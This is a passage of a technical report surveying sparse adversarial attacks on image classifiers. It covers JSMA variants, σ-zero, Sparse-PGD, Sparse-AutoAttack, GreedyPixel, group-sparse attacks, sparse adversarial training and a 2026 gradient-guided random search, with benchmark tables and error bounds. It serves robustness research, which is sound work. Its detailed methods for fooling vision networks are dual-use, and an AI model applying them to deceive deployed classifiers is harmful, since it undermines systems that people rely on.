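Croce and colleagues attacked two ordinary ImageNet networks in 2020 with a budget of 50 pixels, or 0.1% of the image. Sparse-RS could run the network 10,000 times per photograph. The table gives the networks' error rates under attack:

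| Attack | Gradient | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA variant | Exact | 42.6% | 39.6% |
| JSMA variant | Estimated from outputs | 49.6% | 44.8% |
| PGD₀ | Exact | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| PGD₀ | Estimated from outputs | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| Sparse-RS | None | 98.2% | 95.8% |

The JSMA variant changes the pixels that contribute most to the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. It can run on ImageNet-sized photographs because it doesn't need the pair search that kept Carlini and Wagner from running the original on ImageNet, but changing 50 pixels this way has little effect. Networks of this kind misclassify roughly a quarter of the photographs without any attack, and the error rates include these.

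The variant did better with a rough estimate of the gradient than with the exact one. Errors in the estimate may have spread the variant's pixel choices over more of the image. If so, strictly following the exact ranking was part of what held the attack back. PGD₀ did better with the exact gradient, so noise in the gradient doesn't help every attack.

### σ-zero: a smooth stand-in for the count

Because the L0 size has no useful slope, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced it with a smooth function:

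$$\hat\ell_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001$$

An unchanged value counts as 0, a change of 0.01 as about 0.09, and a change of 0.5 as 0.996. The function is about 1,300 times steeper at a change of 0.02 than at 0.5. Gradient descent on it therefore pushes small changes back towards zero and hardly affects large ones.

With $m$ for the margin and $d$ for the number of colour values, the attack minimises

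$$\max(m(x+\delta),\,0) + \mathbf{1}[\text{still correct}] + \frac{1}{d}\,\hat\ell_0(\delta)$$

While the network classifies the image correctly, the first term pushes the image towards misclassification. Once the image is misclassified, that term is zero and only the count has a gradient, so the attack removes changes until the network classifies the image correctly again. The middle term adds a penalty of 1 when the answer is correct and doesn't affect the gradient. The Carlini-Wagner attack has to search for the constant that balances its two aims, but this objective needs no such search.

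Each step of the attack divides the gradient by its largest entry, moves all the values by $\eta$ times the result, and clips them to the valid range. It then cancels every change smaller than a threshold $\tau$. Initially $\eta$ is 1 and $\tau$ is 0.3, so the first step changes only values whose derivative is at least about 30% of the largest. The threshold rises slightly when the network misclassifies the image and falls when it classifies the image correctly. Without the threshold, the attack changed every value a little.

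The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack freezes pixels permanently, whereas σ-zero can restore a change it removed if a single step moves it past the threshold. σ-zero also needs far fewer steps, since it can remove any number of changes at once.

σ-zero is a fewest-change attack that counts colour values. In 2024, with 1,000 steps per image, it succeeded on all 1,000 ImageNet photographs tested against an ordinary network, with a median of 5 changed values and about 1.2 seconds per photograph. The closest competitor needed a median of 7 values and nearly four minutes. Cinà and colleagues assign zero changes to any image that the network already gets wrong, which lowers the median if the test set includes such images.

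### Sparse-PGD: a mask and the pixel values together

*Sparse-PGD* splits the change into two parts, $\delta = p \odot m$. The array $p$ holds a possible change for every pixel in the image. The mask $m$ contains a 1 for each of the $k$ pixels that actually change and a 0 for the rest, and multiplying the two gives the change. Because gradient descent can't adjust a mask of zeros and ones, the attack gives each pixel a continuous score $u_i$ and sets the mask to 1 for the $k$ highest scores. It updates the two parts at every step:

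$$p \leftarrow \text{clip}\left(p + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_p J)\right), \qquad u \leftarrow u + \beta\,\frac{\nabla_u J}{\|\nabla_u J\|_2}$$

The first rule is the gradient-sign step, so this sparse attack uses the sign of the gradient for the values and its size for the locations. For the second rule, the attack ignores the cut to $k$ pixels and approximates the derivative of the loss with respect to a score as

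$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial u_i} \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial \delta_i}\,p_i\,s'(u_i)$$

where $s$ is the logistic sigmoid and colour images again need a sum over channels. The product of slope and stored change estimates how much the loss would rise if the attack switched the pixel on. Carlini and Wagner used the same kind of product to decide which pixel to remove.

A pixel outside the mask keeps its score, which can rise over many steps, whereas PGD₀ restarts it from zero each time. If the mask stays the same for three steps and the network still classifies the image correctly, the attack draws new random scores.

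The attack has two versions, which update $p$ differently. One uses the true gradient and so changes values only for the $k$ pixels in the mask. The other, with an "unprojected" gradient, updates the stored values of all pixels, which prepares the unused ones for a later switch. The 2024 tests on CIFAR-10 used a budget of 20 pixels. The table gives robust accuracy for four networks, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

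| Network trained against | PGD₀ | Sparse-PGD, true gradient | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Last three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity changes | 25.2% | 9.0% | 15.6% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| L2 changes | 22.5% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 12.7% | 7.2% |
| L1 changes | 37.1% | 18.1% | 18.6% | 24.6% | 16.8% |
| Sparse-PGD changes | 86.1% | 84.6% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

Whether Sparse-PGD or σ-zero is stronger depends on the test. Cinà and colleagues found σ-zero ahead of the fixed-budget attacks in 17 of 18 settings, using 1,000 steps and limits on how many colour values could change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found Sparse-PGD ahead on most networks, using 10,000 steps and limits on how many whole pixels could change.

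### Sparse-AutoAttack

Each of the last three attacks in the table is the strongest on at least one of the four networks. Testing with only one of them would therefore overestimate the robustness of some networks, as testing with only the JSMA did for defensive distillation. *Sparse-PGD* combines the three into sparse-AutoAttack, named after AutoAttack, an established set of four attacks for L-infinity and L2 limits.

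The ensemble runs the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD, then the true-gradient version, then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 steps each. Each attack runs only on images that survived the earlier ones, and an image counts as broken if any of the three succeeds. Users don't have to tune any settings. The ensemble omits several refinements of the original AutoAttack, such as momentum and adaptive step sizes, because they didn't help with pixel budgets.

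Sparse-RS, which searches without gradients, protects the evaluation against gradient masking. When the network trained with Sparse-PGD was attacked, Sparse-RS fooled it on about 20 percentage points more of the test images than either version of Sparse-PGD did, which is a typical sign of masking.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes sparse-AutoAttack as the current standard for pixel budgets. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, each Sparse-PGD run takes up to 30,000 forward passes and Sparse-RS takes up to 10,000. An image that survives every attack therefore takes 70,000.

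### Training on sparse attacks

Sparse adversarial training puts a fixed-budget attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the program looks for the most damaging change to at most $k$ pixels and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered images:

$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_n\|_0 \leq k} J(\theta,\, x_n + \delta_n,\, y_n)$$

The attack runs on every batch, so it has to work in a few steps, which rules out CornerSearch and long runs of Sparse-RS.

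In 2019, *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* trained networks with PGD₀. On CIFAR-10, when CornerSearch could change up to 10 pixels, robust accuracy rose from 2.2% for an ordinary network to 46.0%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 88.38% to 82.31%. Stronger attacks later showed that this training gave little protection.

*Sparse-PGD* trains with 20 steps of its own attack per batch and makes three adjustments. It picks one of the two gradient versions at random for each batch, which trains the network against both without extra computation. It waits for 10 unchanged steps before drawing new scores, because frequent restarts would use up too much of a short run. It also uses a larger pixel budget in training than in testing. For example, the network in the last row of the table above was tested with 20 pixels, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives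 its training budget as 120.

*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* attributes the catastrophic overfitting of one-step adversarial training to the attack's choice of pixels. The attack chooses them using the gradient at a single point, and they are often not the most damaging ones. The paper also finds that the loss is less smooth under sparse changes than under L1, L2 or L-infinity changes, which makes the problem worse.

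### GreedyPixel: one ranking, made at the clean image

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, returned to picking pixels one after another in the order of their gradients. For each pixel, their attack adds up the absolute derivatives of the margin over the colour channels:

$$g'_i = \sum_{c} \left|\frac{\partial m(x)}{\partial x_{i,c}}\right|$$

The attack sorts the pixels by this number and works down the list. At each pixel it tries all eight ways of moving the three colours up or down by $\epsilon$, runs the network on each, and keeps the best one only if it lowers the real margin. The attack stops when the network misclassifies the image or when it reaches its limit on runs. If it reaches the end of the list first, it starts again from the top.

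Unlike the JSMA, which computes a new pixel ranking every round, GreedyPixel uses the same ranking throughout. It also tests whether each change helped, which the JSMA never does. The published GreedyPixel algorithm includes a periodic "refresh" of the ranking, but it recomputes the ranking from the original image, so the order stays the same.

Ranking by $g'_i$ is the best choice under a linear approximation if every colour value can move by the same $\epsilon$. It uses the margin, so it compares the correct class only with the highest-scoring other class, whereas the JSMA sums over all the other classes. If changes can be any size, the ranking has the same flaw as the original JSMA map, because it ignores how far each pixel can move within its valid range.

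An attacker who can't see inside the target network can compute the pixel order on a substitute network and test the changes on the target. With $\epsilon$ at 4/255 and a limit of 20,000 runs of the target, this attack fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on every image. It took 1,997 runs on average, and at eight runs per pixel, that means it tried about 250 of the 1,024 pixels on average. On ImageNet photographs it succeeded 60.0% of the time. The 20,000 runs cover only 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels in a full-size photograph.

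Wang and colleagues also compared a version of GreedyPixel with unlimited $\epsilon$ to BruSLe, a black-box attack with a fixed pixel budget. On CIFAR-10, GreedyPixel succeeded on 100% of images and BruSLe on 98.7%. The comparison is fair in the number of runs but not in sparsity, because BruSLe could change only 10 pixels, while GreedyPixel had no pixel budget and used 318 runs on average, enough to try about 40 pixels.

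They also state that after one pass through the list, no single-pixel change can lower the loss further. This doesn't follow, because the attack chose the first pixels' colours before it changed the later ones, and those later changes may have altered which colours are best for the first pixels. The statement would be true after a full pass in which the attack found nothing to change.

### From single pixels to blocks

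Scattered pixels reveal little about which part of an object a classifier depends on, and a sticker or a smudge covers neighbouring pixels. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, extend the idea of a smooth count to groups of values:

$$r(\delta) = \sum_{b} \left(1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_{i \in b}\delta_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right)$$

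When $\sigma$ is small, a group $b$ adds almost 1 to the total as soon as any value in it changes noticeably, and further changes in the same group add almost nothing. The formula therefore counts changed colour values if each group is a single value, changed pixels if each group holds a pixel's three colours, and changed blocks if the groups are larger.

The blocks overlap, which encourages the attack to place its changes next to each other. In a row of pixels where every neighbouring pair forms a block, changing pixels 3 and 4 affects three blocks, while changing pixels 3 and 7 affects four. The attack can therefore build regions of different shapes without a template.

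In Sparse-PGD, the user chooses a shape, such as a square or a letter, and the mask selects positions for that shape instead of single pixels. The user can therefore set the exact number and form of the blocks, which suits a fixed-budget test. The attack by Heshmati and colleagues has no fixed budget and balances the number of groups against the classification loss. It reached a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

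## How far the gradient's ranking of pixels can be trusted

Sparse-PGD uses the gradient for nearly every decision and Sparse-RS does not use it at all, yet each is the stronger attack on some networks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, published in November 2026, measured which of the gradient's predictions remain accurate when a pixel changes completely, and used the results to design a new attack. The paper treats every attack with a pixel budget as a local search. The attack keeps a current set of $k$ changed pixels, proposes a different set, and applies a rule to accept or reject the proposal. Sparse-PGD accepts every proposal, while Sparse-RS proposes sets at random and keeps those that lower the loss.

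### The error bound for one pixel

Suppose an attack changes the $C$ colour values of pixel $i$ by $v$, and let $g_i$ be the derivatives of the margin $m$ with respect to those values. The gradient predicts that the margin will change by $g_i \cdot v$. The prediction would be exact if the derivatives stayed the same while the pixel moved from its old colour to its new one. Let $\lambda_i$ be the fastest rate at which they can change, which is a measure of local curvature. When the pixel has covered a fraction $t$ of the distance, the derivatives have drifted by at most $\lambda_i t \|v\|_2$. Adding up the effect of this drift over the whole distance gives a limit on the error:

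$$\left|\Delta m - g_i \cdot v\right| \leq \int_0^1 \lambda_i\, t\, \|v\|_2^2\, dt = \frac{\lambda_i \|v\|_2^2}{2} \leq \frac{\lambda_i C}{2}$$

The last step holds because no colour value can change by more than 1.

The error in the gradient's estimate shrinks with the square of the step, so it matters much less for attacks that change every pixel slightly than for sparse attacks, which usually move a pixel to the end of its range.

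The largest gain the gradient can predict for a pixel comes from moving each colour value to whichever end of its range lowers the margin:

$$\Phi_i = \sum_c |g_{ic}|\,r_{ic}$$

Here $r_{ic}$ is the room that colour value $c$ has left to move in the helpful direction. The change is certain to lower the margin if $\Phi_i$ is greater than $\lambda_i C/2$. The order of two pixels is certain only if their predicted gains differ by more than the sum of their error limits. For example, with a curvature of 0.2, each colour pixel has an error limit of 0.3. A pixel with a predicted gain of 0.5 is sure to lower the margin, but not necessarily by more than a pixel with a predicted gain of 0.2.

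The researchers tested reliability directly by comparing predicted changes in the margin with true ones. They didn't estimate $\lambda_i$ for any network. ReLU networks have kinks where the derivatives jump, so the bound applies to them only within the regions between kinks.

### Predicted and true effects

They ran a trial search against 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers and 5 ImageNet classifiers, using images left out of the final scores, and paused it before steps 100 and 1,000. At each pause, they took 64 images on which the search hadn't yet succeeded and tested every pixel separately. If the pixel was unchanged, they set it to the extreme colour indicated by the gradient. If it had already been changed, they restored its original colour.

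These are the results before step 1,000. The first two columns of numbers are for pixels the attack might add to its set. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions are perfect, 0 that they are useless, and a negative value that they are misleading.

| Networks | Size of an addition's effect | Ranking of additions | Ranking of removals | Best colour identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training (1) | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 23% |
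| CIFAR-10, L-infinity training (5) | 0.17 to 0.19 | 0.22 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.37 | 26–33% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 training (4) | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.27 | 0.36 to 0.44 | 30–36% |
| CIFAR-10, Sparse-PGD training (2) | −0.29 and −0.13 | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 | 13% and 11% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training (1) | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.43 | 21% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity training (4) | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 | 15–23% |

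The predicted effect sizes are poor in every case. Even the highest correlation, 0.28, means the predictions explain only about 8% of the variation in the true effects. On ImageNet, the predictions are useless or misleading.

Adversarial training explains part of the pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that it greatly reduces the curvature of the loss near ordinary images, which makes first-order predictions more accurate. In both image collections, the networks with L-infinity or L2 training do have higher correlations than the ordinary ones. These correlations are still low, probably because the search visits images with dozens of fully altered pixels, far outside the region that this training smooths. Training against sparse changes had the opposite effect and reversed the rankings.

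The pixels the gradient ranks highest can be worse choices than those it ranks low. On two ImageNet networks with L-infinity training, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, the gradient predicted that changing one of the top 0.1% of unchanged pixels (about 50 per image) would lower the margin by 0.074 and 0.079 respectively. Changing one actually raised the margin by an average of 0.020 and 0.053, while changing a low-ranked pixel raised it by only 0.003 and 0.006. Some top-ranked pixels may still be useful despite these averages, so the figures are a reason to test the top candidates before keeping them, not to rule them out.

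On two of the CIFAR-10 networks, the top-ranked pixels did lower the margin, but only by 16% and 20% of the predicted amount.

The paper concludes that the pixels with the largest gradients are also the most non-linear. The small AND network from the start of the report behaves this way too, since its slope is steepest where its output can't rise much further. The ranking probably also becomes less reliable because, by step 1,000, the search has already made many of the changes that work, which leaves a growing share of wrong predictions among the pixels that still look promising. On the three convolutional ImageNet networks with L-infinity training, gradient-guided swaps succeeded 1.2 to 2.2 times as often as Sparse-RS's random ones before step 100, but only 0.5 to 0.8 times as often before step 1,000.

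The gradient is more useful for choosing a pixel's colour than for choosing which pixel to change. A colour pixel has eight extreme colours, so a random guess finds the best one 12.5% of the time. On CIFAR-10 networks with L-infinity or L2 training, the signs of the three derivatives gave the best colour 26% to 36% of the time. Choosing a colour requires only these three signs, whereas choosing a pixel requires comparing thousands of predicted gains, each with its own error.

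For removals, the attack estimates how much a changed pixel $j$ contributes as

$$\kappa_j = -g_j \cdot v_j$$

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack uses the same product of slope and change to decide which pixel to freeze. On ImageNet, this ranking of pixels to freeze was far more reliable than the ranking of additions. The error bound doesn't explain the difference, because restoring a fully changed pixel is as large a step as changing it was. On CIFAR-10, $\kappa_j$ was more reliable on the networks where one existing attack, Sparse-PGD, beat another, Sparse-RS. The correlation was at least 0.36 on those five networks and at most 0.25 on the other seven.

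### Gradient-guided random search

The new attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS), keeps the acceptance rule of Sparse-RS and uses the gradient to choose its proposals. It starts with $k$ random pixels in random colours and then repeats these steps until the network misclassifies the image:

1. Draw new pixels to add, with a mild preference for a high $\Phi_i$.
2. Draw the same number of changed pixels to restore, with a strong preference for a low $\kappa_j$.
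3. Give each new pixel the extreme colour that the signs of its derivatives favour.
4. Run the network on the result and keep the swap only if the margin fell.
5. If the swap failed, exclude its pixels from further proposals until another swap succeeds.

The attack first swaps 80% of the changed pixels, then shrinks the swaps on the same schedule as Sparse-RS. If too few pixels are left to propose, it clears its list of excluded pixels. It uses the gradient of the margin near the class boundary and the gradient of the cross-entropy elsewhere.

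A temperature $T$ controls how closely the draws follow each ranking. The attack draws a pixel with probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $z$ is the pixel's score in standard deviations above the average. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal, as it does in defensive distillation. GRS uses $T = 4$ for additions and $T = 1$ for removals. A pixel four standard deviations above the average is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one at $T = 4$, and about 55 times as likely at $T = 1$.

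The four-pixel classifier from the earlier examples can illustrate one step. The attacker may change one pixel and starts by darkening pixel 3, which cuts the margin from 1.5 to 0.75. The table shows the options for replacing it, with probabilities computed from the margin's gradient:

| New pixel | Predicted gain | Probability at T = 4 | Probability at T = 1 | Margin after the swap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
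| 1 | 2.5 | 45% | 77% | −1 | Fools the network |
| 2 | 1 | 31% | 16% | 0.5 | Kept |
| 4 | 0.15 | 25% | 7% | 1.35 | Rejected |

The functions here are linear, so the ranking is correct and the lower temperature is better. On a real network with a misleading ranking, the higher temperature limits how much the ranking reduces the success rate. If the scores follow a normal distribution and contain no information about which changes help, the paper's bound implies that proposals succeed at least 97% as often as random ones at $T = 4$, and at least 61% as often at $T = 1$.

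Real scores have more extreme values than a normal distribution, especially on ImageNet. On the three convolutional networks with L-infinity training, the top 1% of pixels received 18% to 24% of the draws even at a temperature of $T = 4$. At $T = 2$, the attack was in effect choosing between about two pixels out of 50,126. Lowering the temperature for additions from 4 to 1 weakened the attack on the two ImageNet networks the researchers used for tuning, raising robust accuracy from 7.4% to 13.0% on one and from 7.8% to 11.0% on the other.

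The removal ranking is reliable enough to follow closely. On the ImageNet networks with L-infinity training, restoring a pixel drawn at $T = 1$ lost 35% to 37% less margin than restoring a random one. At $T = 4$, the loss was only 13% to 14% smaller. The ban on repeats is necessary because the gradient stays the same until a swap succeeds, so the search would otherwise keep picking the same few pixels.

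*Oops I Took A Gradient* (2021) had already combined gradient-based proposals with an acceptance test, to sample from probability distributions over discrete data. Its test, the Metropolis-Hastings rule, sometimes accepts a less probable state, as sampling requires, whereas GRS never accepts a change that raises the margin.

### Scores against the other attacks

The researchers compared the attacks on 1,000 or 2,000 images per network that they hadn't used for tuning, with 10,000 steps each. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The pixel budget is 20 on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. The Sparse-PGD column shows the better of its two versions.

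| Network | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | σ-zero | PGD₀ | GreedyPixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, PreAct ResNet-18 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 23.3 | 23.7 | 49.3 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, ResNet-18 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 5.0 | 23.4 | 21.4 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, WideResNet, first | 9.1 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 20.1 | 27.6 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, WideResNet, second | 8.7 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 18.8 | 25.7 | 48.2 |
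| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, XCiT transformer | 9.7 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 28.3 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, ResNet-18 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 26.9 | 15.1 | 58.4 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 48.2 | 42.2 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, XCiT transformer | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 37.2 | 55.1 | 58.6 |

GRS was significantly stronger than the three-attack ensemble on four of the five CIFAR-10 networks with L-infinity training, and level with it on the fifth. Across all 18 main settings, GRS was significantly stronger on 8, and it was stronger than the ensemble or within one percentage point of it on all but one, the L2-trained ResNet-18 in the table.

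GRS also takes less computation than the ensemble. Its 10,000 steps take as much computation as 30,000 forward passes, compared with up to 70,000 for the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, it ran 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than running all three of the ensemble's members in full. An earlier version of GRS, given roughly as much computation as the ensemble, was significantly stronger on 8 of 13 CIFAR-10 settings and level on 4.

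No single attack finds every adversarial example. Across all CIFAR-10 settings, GRS broke 455 images that the ensemble missed and missed 263 that the ensemble broke. Counting an image as broken if either attack succeeds lowers the ImageNet transformer's robust accuracy from 26.4% to 23.4%.

The comparison puts two of the other attacks at a disadvantage. σ-zero is designed to minimise the number of changed colour values, but the budget counts whole pixels. Wang and colleagues designed GreedyPixel mainly for small changes to many pixels. To keep it within budget, the researchers let it change only the $k$ pixels that ranked highest on the clean image.

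On the nine CIFAR-10 networks with L-infinity or L2 training, GreedyPixel left robust accuracy at 48% to 69%, whereas Sparse-RS, which picks pixels at random, brought it down to between 5.8% and 18.2%. GreedyPixel tries all eight extreme colours at each pixel and keeps only improvements, so its main weakness here must be its choice of pixels. The gradient's ranking does help in the setting GreedyPixel was designed for. Wang and colleagues found that the loss fell fastest when they ordered pixels by the target network's own gradient, more slowly with a substitute network's gradient, and slowest with a random order. Both results fit the error bound, which is much tighter for small changes.

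### What happens when the attack accepts every swap

To find out which parts of GRS matter, the researchers removed them one at a time. Dropping the acceptance test did by far the most damage. Accepting every swap raised robust accuracy by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points on the five CIFAR-10 settings they tested and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on ImageNet. The table also shows a version that keeps the test but picks pixels and colours at random:

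| CIFAR-10 network | Pixel budget | GRS | Accepts every swap | Random proposals, with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5 | 6.0% | 17.5% | 7.1% |
| L-infinity, PreAct ResNet-18 | 20 | 4.6% | 26.1% | 7.5% |
| L-infinity, ResNet-18 | 20 | 5.0% | 25.6% | 10.1% |
| L2, ResNet-18 | 20 | 6.4% | 24.4% | 12.2% |
| Sparse-PGD training | 20 | 58.0% | 87.2% | 61.8% |

On all five networks, a search that tests its changes but doesn't use the gradient does better than one that uses the gradient but doesn't test its changes. On the last network, the attack was almost useless when it accepted every swap, since the network classifies only about 90% of clean images correctly.

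A simplified model shows why the test matters so much. Suppose that 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, and that an attack with a budget of 20 must include at least 10 of them. If the gradient carries no information and the attack accepts everything, the chance that any given set works is at most

$$\binom{20}{10}\left(\frac{50}{1024}\right)^{10} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-8}$$

or one in about 70 million. If the attack swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements, it holds on to every helpful pixel it finds. With $j$ helpful pixels in the set, a swap succeeds when it removes an unhelpful pixel and adds a helpful one, which has a probability of

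$$\frac{20 - j}{20} \times \frac{50 - j}{1004}$$

The first helpful pixel takes about 20 swaps, the tenth about 45, and all ten together about 300.

The model assumes that the effects of different pixels add up, and the measurements support this. The effect of a swap correlated at 0.95 or more with the sum of the effects of its addition and its removal. The model also assumes that the gradient carries no information, which is an extreme case, so the real penalty for accepting everything is smaller.

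The remaining parts of GRS had modest effects. Allowing repeated proposals raised robust accuracy by 1.1 to 2.0 points on three ImageNet networks and by 4.0 points on the CIFAR-10 network trained with Sparse-PGD. In the earlier version of GRS, choosing colours at random weakened the attack by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and choosing pixels at random weakened it by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

### Limitations and an unexplained result

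The bounds apply to single steps and, without values for the curvature, can't predict how well an attack will do on a given network. GRS also needs the gradient, so it can't replace Sparse-RS when the attacker has no access to the weights. The researchers chose three of GRS's settings from nine variants tested on two ImageNet networks, which may have favoured those networks. On the evaluation images, the three settings lowered robust accuracy by 2.3 and 2.8 points on those two networks, but by 0.9 to 1.6 points on the other three. The ensemble was significantly stronger than GRS on the L2-trained ResNet-18 and, with a budget of 100 pixels, on the ordinary ImageNet network, where it reduced robust accuracy to 0.3%, compared with 0.9% for GRS.

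The results on the two networks trained with Sparse-PGD remain unexplained. On one, the gap between Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS suggested gradient masking. The gap is even wider on the other, where *Sparse-PGD* reports a robust accuracy of about 75% under its own attack and 36.2% under Sparse-RS. The later measurements also suggest masking, since both rankings are reversed on these networks and the predicted colours are no better than chance. GRS should therefore do no better than random search. It matched Sparse-RS on one network but was 3.4 percentage points stronger on the other, where it broke 101 images that Sparse-RS missed and missed 33 that Sparse-RS broke.

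The earlier version of GRS allowed repeats and reached the same 58.0% on that network, while random proposals in the same code reached 61.8%, so the ban on repeats can't be the whole explanation. The measurements average over single changes at two moments and may miss something that helps over a whole run.

### What this suggests about the JSMA

The 2026 study cites the JSMA but did not test it, so applying the study's results to the JSMA is an inference. The JSMA recomputes its ranking every round, which should make its choices better than GreedyPixel's. But it always takes the top-ranked pair, changes both pixels as far as they can go, and keeps the change even if the target class's score falls. It also never removes a pixel, so it relies entirely on the ranking of additions, which was less reliable on ImageNet.

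The error bound also applies to the JSMA's own predictions. A full change to two greyscale pixels has a squared length of at most 2, so the error can be as large as $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is now the curvature for the pair. When a prediction is wrong and the change sets the attack back, the attack has to change more pixels to compensate. This may partly explain why Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, which readjusts and removes pixels, needed to change at most a third as many pixels as the JSMA for a random target.

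The closest direct test is one that Croce and colleagues ran on ImageNet, using a JSMA variant that also keeps every change it makes. The variant did far worse than Sparse-RS, a random search, when any wrong class counted as success, and worse still when the attack had to reach a chosen class, which is the JSMA's original task. On that task, with up to 150 pixels changed, it succeeded on 0.4% of images for one network and 1.4% for the other, compared with 98.2% and 95.6% for Sparse-RS. Part of the gap is due to computation, since Sparse-RS could run the network 100,000 times per image, while the variant computed at most 150 gradients.

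The 2026 figures may not apply directly to the JSMA. GRS can lose a useful pixel when it accepts a bad swap, whereas the JSMA keeps every useful pixel it has found, so the penalty of 9.1 to 29.2 points isn't an estimate of what the JSMA loses. The correlations come from images that had resisted hundreds of search steps, but the JSMA starts from a clean image, where the gradient may be a better guide. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, gradient-guided swaps succeeded 1.8 times as often as random ones before step 100, but no more often before step 1,000. The study didn't include MNIST, where the JSMA's 97% success rate shows that its ranking was good enough for that task.

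Papernot and colleagues suggested that an attacker interested in a single image could fine-tune the changes to reduce their number, but their algorithm has no step for this. Testing whether each change helped would take little extra computation, because the JSMA already runs the network after every change to check the predicted class. It could also check whether the target class had gained on the leading class, and undo the change if not. It would then have to exclude the rejected pair of pixels, because the unchanged Jacobian would rank that pair first again.
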